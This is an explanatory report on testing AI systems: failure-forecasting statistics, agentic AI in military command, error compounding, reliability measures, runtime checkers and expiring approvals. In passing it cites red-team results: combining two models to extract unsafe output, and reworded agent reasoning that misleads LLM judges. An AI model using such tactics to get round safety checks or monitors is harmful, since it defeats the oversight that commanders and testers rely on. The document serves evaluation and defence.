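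Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, compared these methods on pictures and film reviews, repeating the experiments with 100 separately trained models. They used a standard measure of how early the failures appear. For n tests and m failures, it is

1 − (sum of the failures' positions) / (nm) + 1/(2n)

If two of ten tests fail and the expert reaches those two first and third, the measure is 1 − 4/20 + 1/20 = 85%. If the expert reaches them ninth and tenth, it is 10%. A random order gives 50% on average.

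| Method | Handwritten digits | Corrupted digits | Film reviews | Corrupted reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGini | 98% | 88% | 74% | 69% |
| One minus highest probability | 98% | 88% | 74% | 69% |
| Novelty (best version) | 92% | 70% | 66% | 65% |
| Neuron coverage (a typical version) | 50% | 56% | 51% | 50% |

The simplest score did as well as DeepGini. On the film reviews the two had to tie, because they put inputs in the same order when a model has only two categories, here positive and negative. Novelty did worse than these two scores but better than neuron coverage, and it was much slower, taking over 17 minutes to order the digits, compared with about a second for DeepGini. Neuron coverage was hardly better than chance. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (2026), which compares a newer method with 23 others, also notes that earlier studies found little connection between neuron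 coverage and faults.

The choice of test data affects such comparisons. The original DeepGini study used pictures that a program had altered just enough to change the model's answer. The model tends to give two categories similar probabilities on such pictures, so uncertainty scores detect them easily. DeepGini scored over 98% on them, but about ten points less when Weiss and Tonella used more realistic corruption, such as noise and blur.

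Only some of the earlier findings held in a replication on language models that analyse program code. In *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2026) tested 13 ways to choose tests on 17 models that looked for duplicated code, security holes or poor design. Uncertainty scores were good at finding failures early, while measures of the model's internal activity were more reliable for choosing a sample to estimate accuracy. Results varied a great deal between tasks and models. The researchers excluded models that write text or code, because these scores don't carry over directly to whole sequences of words.

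For the depot, the closest substitute is semantic entropy, which could help experts choose among questions of the same kind. It shouldn't replace the factors, because if the system retrieved the obsolete edition every time, the question would score low and be reviewed last. The planner can check any method by applying it to the 100 random questions after the experts have marked them and calculating how early it would have ranked the failures.

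### Forecasting failures in service

Users will ask far more questions than any test contains. Jones and colleagues estimate the risk at that scale by extrapolating from the probability that each test question produces a particular bad output.

For the depot, the bad output might be an answer that cites a withdrawn edition. The method works as follows:

1. The tester asks each of m questions many times and records the share p of bad outputs. For some outputs, the tester can calculate p directly from the model's word probabilities.
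2. The tester converts each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. The tester takes the ten highest scores and notes what share S of the questions score at least that high. For the highest of 1,000 questions, S is 1/1,000, and for the tenth highest it is 10/1,000.
4. The tester fits a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, to these ten points.
5. To forecast the worst question among n in service, the tester sets S to 1/n, reads the score off the line and converts it back into a probability.

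The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. The upper tail of many distributions follows such a line closely.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 questions, the tenth worst produces a bad output 0.1% of the time and the worst 1% of the time. For simplicity, draw the line through these two points alone. The value of −ln p falls from 6.91 to 4.61, or by a third, as S becomes ten times smaller. If the line continues, −ln p falls by another third for every tenfold increase in the number of questions:

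| Number of questions | −ln p | Forecast for the worst question |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.61 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 3.07 | 5% |
| 100,000 | 2.05 | 13% |

The forecast suggests that among 100,000 questions, at least one will cause the failure about once in eight attempts. From the test results alone, a planner might conclude that no question causes it more than 1% of the time.

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% were. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by far more than a factor of ten, although mostly where the probabilities were tiny.

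The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Forecasting too high is the better error, since a low forecast can give a developer false confidence. The researchers also used the forecasts to decide whether to search for bad outputs with many requests from a cheap model or fewer from an expensive one. They chose correctly 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, they were right 79% of the time.

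The depot would have to check the method's assumptions. The test questions must come from the same source as the questions asked in service, so the forecast doesn't cover a new manual, a new group of users or an attacker who adapts. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts only up to a thousand times the size of the test. The line depends on ten questions, so a different sample could give a noticeably different forecast, and a small test may contain no questions from the most dangerous part of the tail.

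The method also needs far more answers than experts can mark. Asking 1,000 questions 100 times each produces 100,000 answers, which would take nearly 17,000 hours to mark at ten minutes per answer. The depot can therefore use the method only for failures that a program can recognise, such as a citation of a withdrawn edition or a safety distance below the legal minimum. The tester can reduce the amount of computing by asking every question a few times, then repeating only those that look most likely to be among the worst ten.

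A forecast applies to one version of the system and its documents. Lanus and colleagues recommend periodic tests for systems that receive periodic updates, and warn that testers miss faults if they test less often than the system changes. The depot continually adds new editions of manuals, and each one makes an older edition obsolete. An expert needs 15 hours to repeat the array's 90 questions, which is practical after every monthly update. Repeating the full set of 400 may be practical only when the language model changes.

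## AI agents in military command: when the envelope is hard to state

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it carry out a task in many steps. Unlike the depot's system, which searches a fixed collection of documents, an agent chooses its own sources, uses tools such as databases and other programs, and may keep a memory from one session to the next. Its makers therefore can't list in advance everything it will read or do, which makes its performance envelope hard to state.

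The US military plans to use AI agents in command and control, the work of directing forces. On 25 June 2026 it announced Agent Network, whose agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options within seconds. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* promises rigorous testing and states that the agents do not select or strike targets on their own. The department's project list on ai.mil says the project covers work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", where the kill chain is the steps from finding a target to attacking it. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) reports that a defence official outside the project said keeping track of how every agent performs is a major challenge.

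### Eight assumptions behind ordinary tests

Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, asked how much confidence existing test methods can justify for such systems. They collected 240 test practices from 26 public documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and worked out what each practice takes for granted about the system under test. They found eight assumptions, in four groups:

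| Group | What ordinary tests assume | How agents weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Testers can sort behaviour into classes and try an example of each | An agent puts together new sequences of actions for each task |
| Specifiability | Testers know what kinds of input will arrive | An agent picks its sources during the task |
| Specifiability | The connected tools and systems stay the same | New tools and agents can join after approval |
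| Stability | Repeated trials are independent samples of one process | Each step depends on earlier ones, and memory can link one trial to the next |
| Stability | Results stay valid until somebody declares a change | Memory alters behaviour while the software version stays the same |
| Stability | The goal stays fixed | An agent splits a goal into smaller ones and reorders them |
| Composability | Parts that work alone are a good guide to the whole | Agents send each other free text that nobody specified in advance |
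| Supervisability | A person understands the system and can step in in time | Agents may act too fast, and change too much, for a person to follow |

Richard and colleagues reasoned from how agents work and ran no tests of their own. Classified programmes may already have solved some of these problems. The composability row has some experimental support. Richard and colleagues cite Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), who found that an attacker could get unsafe output 43% of the time by combining two models, but less than 3% of the time with either model alone.

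The promise that commanders stay in charge depends most on supervisability, but Richard and colleagues don't assess how to demonstrate it, because that requires experiments on people. An officer who approves 99% of an agent's recommendations may have a very good agent or may have stopped checking. Richard and colleagues suggest recording each rejection and the reason for it. A tester could also insert some bad recommendations during an exercise and count how many the officer rejects.

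### A sound result that does not carry over

In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent tracks military units and proposes new tasks for them. A tester sorts the proposals into classes and checks an example from the class "reassign one unit". The agent moves a maintenance unit from one support area to another, and experts agree that the move is right.

The agent later proposes another reassignment. It would move the unit that screens the main force one hour before that force goes into action, leaving the main force exposed when it is most vulnerable. The proposal belongs to the same class as the earlier one, so under the tester's method, the earlier success counts as evidence for it.

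Richard and colleagues divide the case for trusting a system into claims, evidence, and an argument that connects them. Here the test was sound, but the argument failed because it treated the two moves as alike. Even 300 correct maintenance moves would support a 1% bound on the error rate only for maintenance moves.

The tester can handle this case by adding the unit's role and the timing as factors, but agents can combine moves in far more ways than anyone can classify. With 50 units and 20 possible tasks, there are 50 × 19 = 950 ways to reassign one unit, and about 860 million sequences of three reassignments. It may be more practical to define which moves need a commander's approval and test whether the agent stays within that limit.

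### Errors along a chain

Suppose a task takes 20 steps, each step succeeds independently 99% of the time, and a single error ruins the task. The chance that the whole task succeeds is

0.99^20 ≈ 0.82

or 82%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* uses the same assumptions to find the longest task an agent can manage. If p is the success rate per step and s the success rate required for the whole task, the number of steps H satisfies p^H = s, so

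H = ln s / ln p

An agent that succeeds at each step 99% of the time has about a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing a 693-step task, so a small improvement per step allows much longer tasks. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) also reports that real models don't keep a constant success rate per step and sometimes correct their mistakes.

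If each step still succeeds in 99% of runs but the steps aren't independent, the true figure could be as high as 99% or as low as 80%, rather than 82%. It is 99% when all the failures occur in the same runs, perhaps because one bad source spoils every step. It is 80% when no two failures share a run, because 20 × 1% = 20% of runs then fail.

Success rates drop further if steps become harder during a long task. If a step succeeds 99% of the time in a short test but 97% of the time during a mission, only 54% of 20-step missions succeed. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports such an effect in four experiments with two reasoning models. When Zhao asked for twice as many steps, average accuracy fell on the first steps, which were the same in both versions of the task. Longer lists in the prompt seemed to cause the largest part of the drop.

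If the agent repairs half of its errors before they do harm, the success rate on 20-step tasks rises to about 90%. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model examine 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. The sample leaves out successful runs, so it can't show how often agents recover, but it suggests that a separate checker reading the ignored evidence could catch many errors.

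Comparing short tasks with long ones doesn't reveal how reliability changes during a task. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord proposed that agents fail at a constant rate per unit of task length, measured by the time a person would need. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would then complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. Ord has since concluded that the failure rate probably falls as a task goes on. Zhao shows that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same apparent decline. Suppose an agent gets through each hour of an easy task 90% of the time and each hour of a hard task 10% of the time. If half the tasks are easy, it completes 50% of one-hour tasks and 41% of two-hour tasks. It seems to become more reliable in the second hour, although its failure rate never changes within a task.

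A planner can avoid much of this difficulty by testing whole missions at their real length. To support a claim that at most 1% of 20-step missions fail, the planner needs 299 missions without a failure, or 5,980 steps. Testing steps separately would mean showing that at most about 1 step in 2,000 fails, which takes 5,962 steps without a failure. That is only 18 fewer steps, and the result holds only if steps fail independently.

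### Narrower claims that tests could support

Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record doesn't support broad claims about a whole system. They think testers could still support some narrower claims if the methods mature.

A **bounded mission envelope** is the claim that the agent works in one stated role under stated conditions. For the force-allocation agent, the role might be proposing moves of support units in one region, using six named data feeds. The evidence would come from scenarios sampled across those conditions, much as robotaxi companies test across an operational design domain. But a road's weather and speed limits are easier to list than the conditions of a battle, where an enemy tries to create situations the planner left out.

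Testers need to check an agent's whole sequence of actions as well as its final recommendation, because an agent can reach a good recommendation through unacceptable steps, such as relying on a poisoned source that happens to be right this time. This requires a log of every step and a standard for which steps are acceptable. Experts can mark the logs, but this is slow. Language models can mark them faster, but Richard and colleagues cite two results that cast doubt on their reliability. In a benchmark, no model judged agents well across all types of task. In a study, rewriting an agent's stated reasoning without changing its actions raised judges' false-positive rates by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues consider such judges better suited to finding suspicious runs than to certifying a system.

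A checker between the model and its tools can block forbidden actions while the agent runs, similar to the monitors used in runtime assurance. For example, it might stop the agent from sending orders to a screening unit without a commander's approval. Testers need to show that the checker checks every action and blocks the forbidden ones, and they may be able to prove this mathematically if the rule is precise. A checker cannot enforce "Do not expose the main force" until somebody defines exposure in terms of positions and times. Testers have tried such checkers only under a narrow range of conditions.

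**Measured variation between runs.** Testers repeat a task with the same model, settings, tools and starting memory. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, score the consistency of the outcomes by taking the share p of successful runs for each task and averaging

(2p − 1)²

over all tasks. An agent that always succeeds on eight tasks and always fails on two scores 1. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time on each of the ten scores 0.36. Both have the same average success rate, but a commander can learn which two tasks to keep away from the first agent.

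A small number of runs makes an agent look more consistent than it is. With K independent runs per task, the expected score is too high by 4p(1 − p)/K, where p is now the true success rate. The second agent's score would average 0.49 with five runs per task and 0.37 with 50. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy.

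Repeating a few tasks many times cannot replace testing many tasks. Zhao cites an analysis of data from METR, a group that evaluates AI models. In 83% of sets of runs, all the runs had the same outcome, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent. A planner therefore needs repeats to measure variation and new tasks to measure the failure rate. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting minimum acceptable results before the runs and reporting each measure separately, which makes it harder to excuse a bad result afterwards or hide it in an average.

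### An expiry date and an owner

In another of the paper's scenarios, sound test evidence goes out of date even though nobody has changed the software. An agent maintains a picture of the ships and aircraft around a naval task group. When one watch relieves another, the new officer inherits the picture, including the agent's own guesses from earlier shifts, which aren't distinguished from observations. The agent's memory now affects its behaviour in ways that the tests didn't cover, but no rule requires a new test because the version number is the same. Wiping the memory would restore the tested state but remove the continuity that makes the agent useful.

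Richard and colleagues propose that evidence should expire under defined conditions and that somebody should own the remaining uncertainty. They describe several ways to decide when a new test is due:

- The operator keeps a frozen copy of the approved system, feeds it a sample of live inputs, and compares its behaviour with that of the agent in service.
- A measured change in behaviour reopens the approval.
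- The authority approves a limited range of changes in advance, as the FDA does for medical software.

The frozen copy helps detect slow change, which a monitor can miss if its baseline keeps moving. Suppose a monitor compares each month with the last and raises an alarm at a drop of 2 percentage points. If the success rate falls by 1 point a month, it will be 12 points lower after a year without an alarm. Comparing the system with the frozen copy would reveal the fall, but some differences will be useful adaptation, and an expert has to distinguish those from decline.

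Richard and colleagues do not specify how much change should trigger a new test. Ordinary variation in results limits how small a change testers can detect. If an agent succeeds on 90% of missions, a tester needs about 680 missions both before and after a suspected change to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 85%. A trigger based on 100 missions would either miss such a fall or raise many false alarms. For rare but serious failures, retesting on a fixed date is safer than waiting for a measurable change.

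They also let the authority that approves fielding judge what is acceptable, and they make no one else responsible for the expiry date. That authority is a reasonable choice because it can withdraw its approval, but it is also under pressure to field new models within 30 days, which gives it a reason to choose distant dates. It would be better for an independent test organisation to propose the date and for a named official to sign any extension. The Pentagon's test office could propose the date, but it has been short of staff since the 2025 cuts. The Barrier Removal Board could presumably waive the date unless Congress wrote it into law.

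Approvals that expire can still allow rapid fielding if they start small. An authority could approve an agent for one low-risk role for 60 days, then widen the role as evidence accumulates. This would suit generative models, which Kane and Chaudhry argue change so often that the "test now, deploy forever" approach is obsolete. If the model were replaced every month, most of the old evidence would stop applying anyway, so the expiry date would matter mainly for agents that keep the same model and accumulate memory.

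The workload of checking missions is harder to reconcile with speed. If an expert needs an hour to check each mission, checking 299 missions takes almost two people a month. The official who spoke to Defense One described letting people across the department build their own agents. Retesting fifty agents every month would take about 93 experts working full time. The department could reserve full retests for agents that influence targeting or the movement of forces, and limit the rest to tasks whose errors are easy to reverse.

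Someone must also decide what happens if the evidence expires during an operation. Switching the agent off could leave a headquarters without a tool it relies on, while extending the approval automatically would make the expiry date meaningless. The agent could instead fall back to a narrower role, such as finding documents without recommending action. Staff would have to practise working that way beforehand, or the official would find it very hard to refuse an extension.
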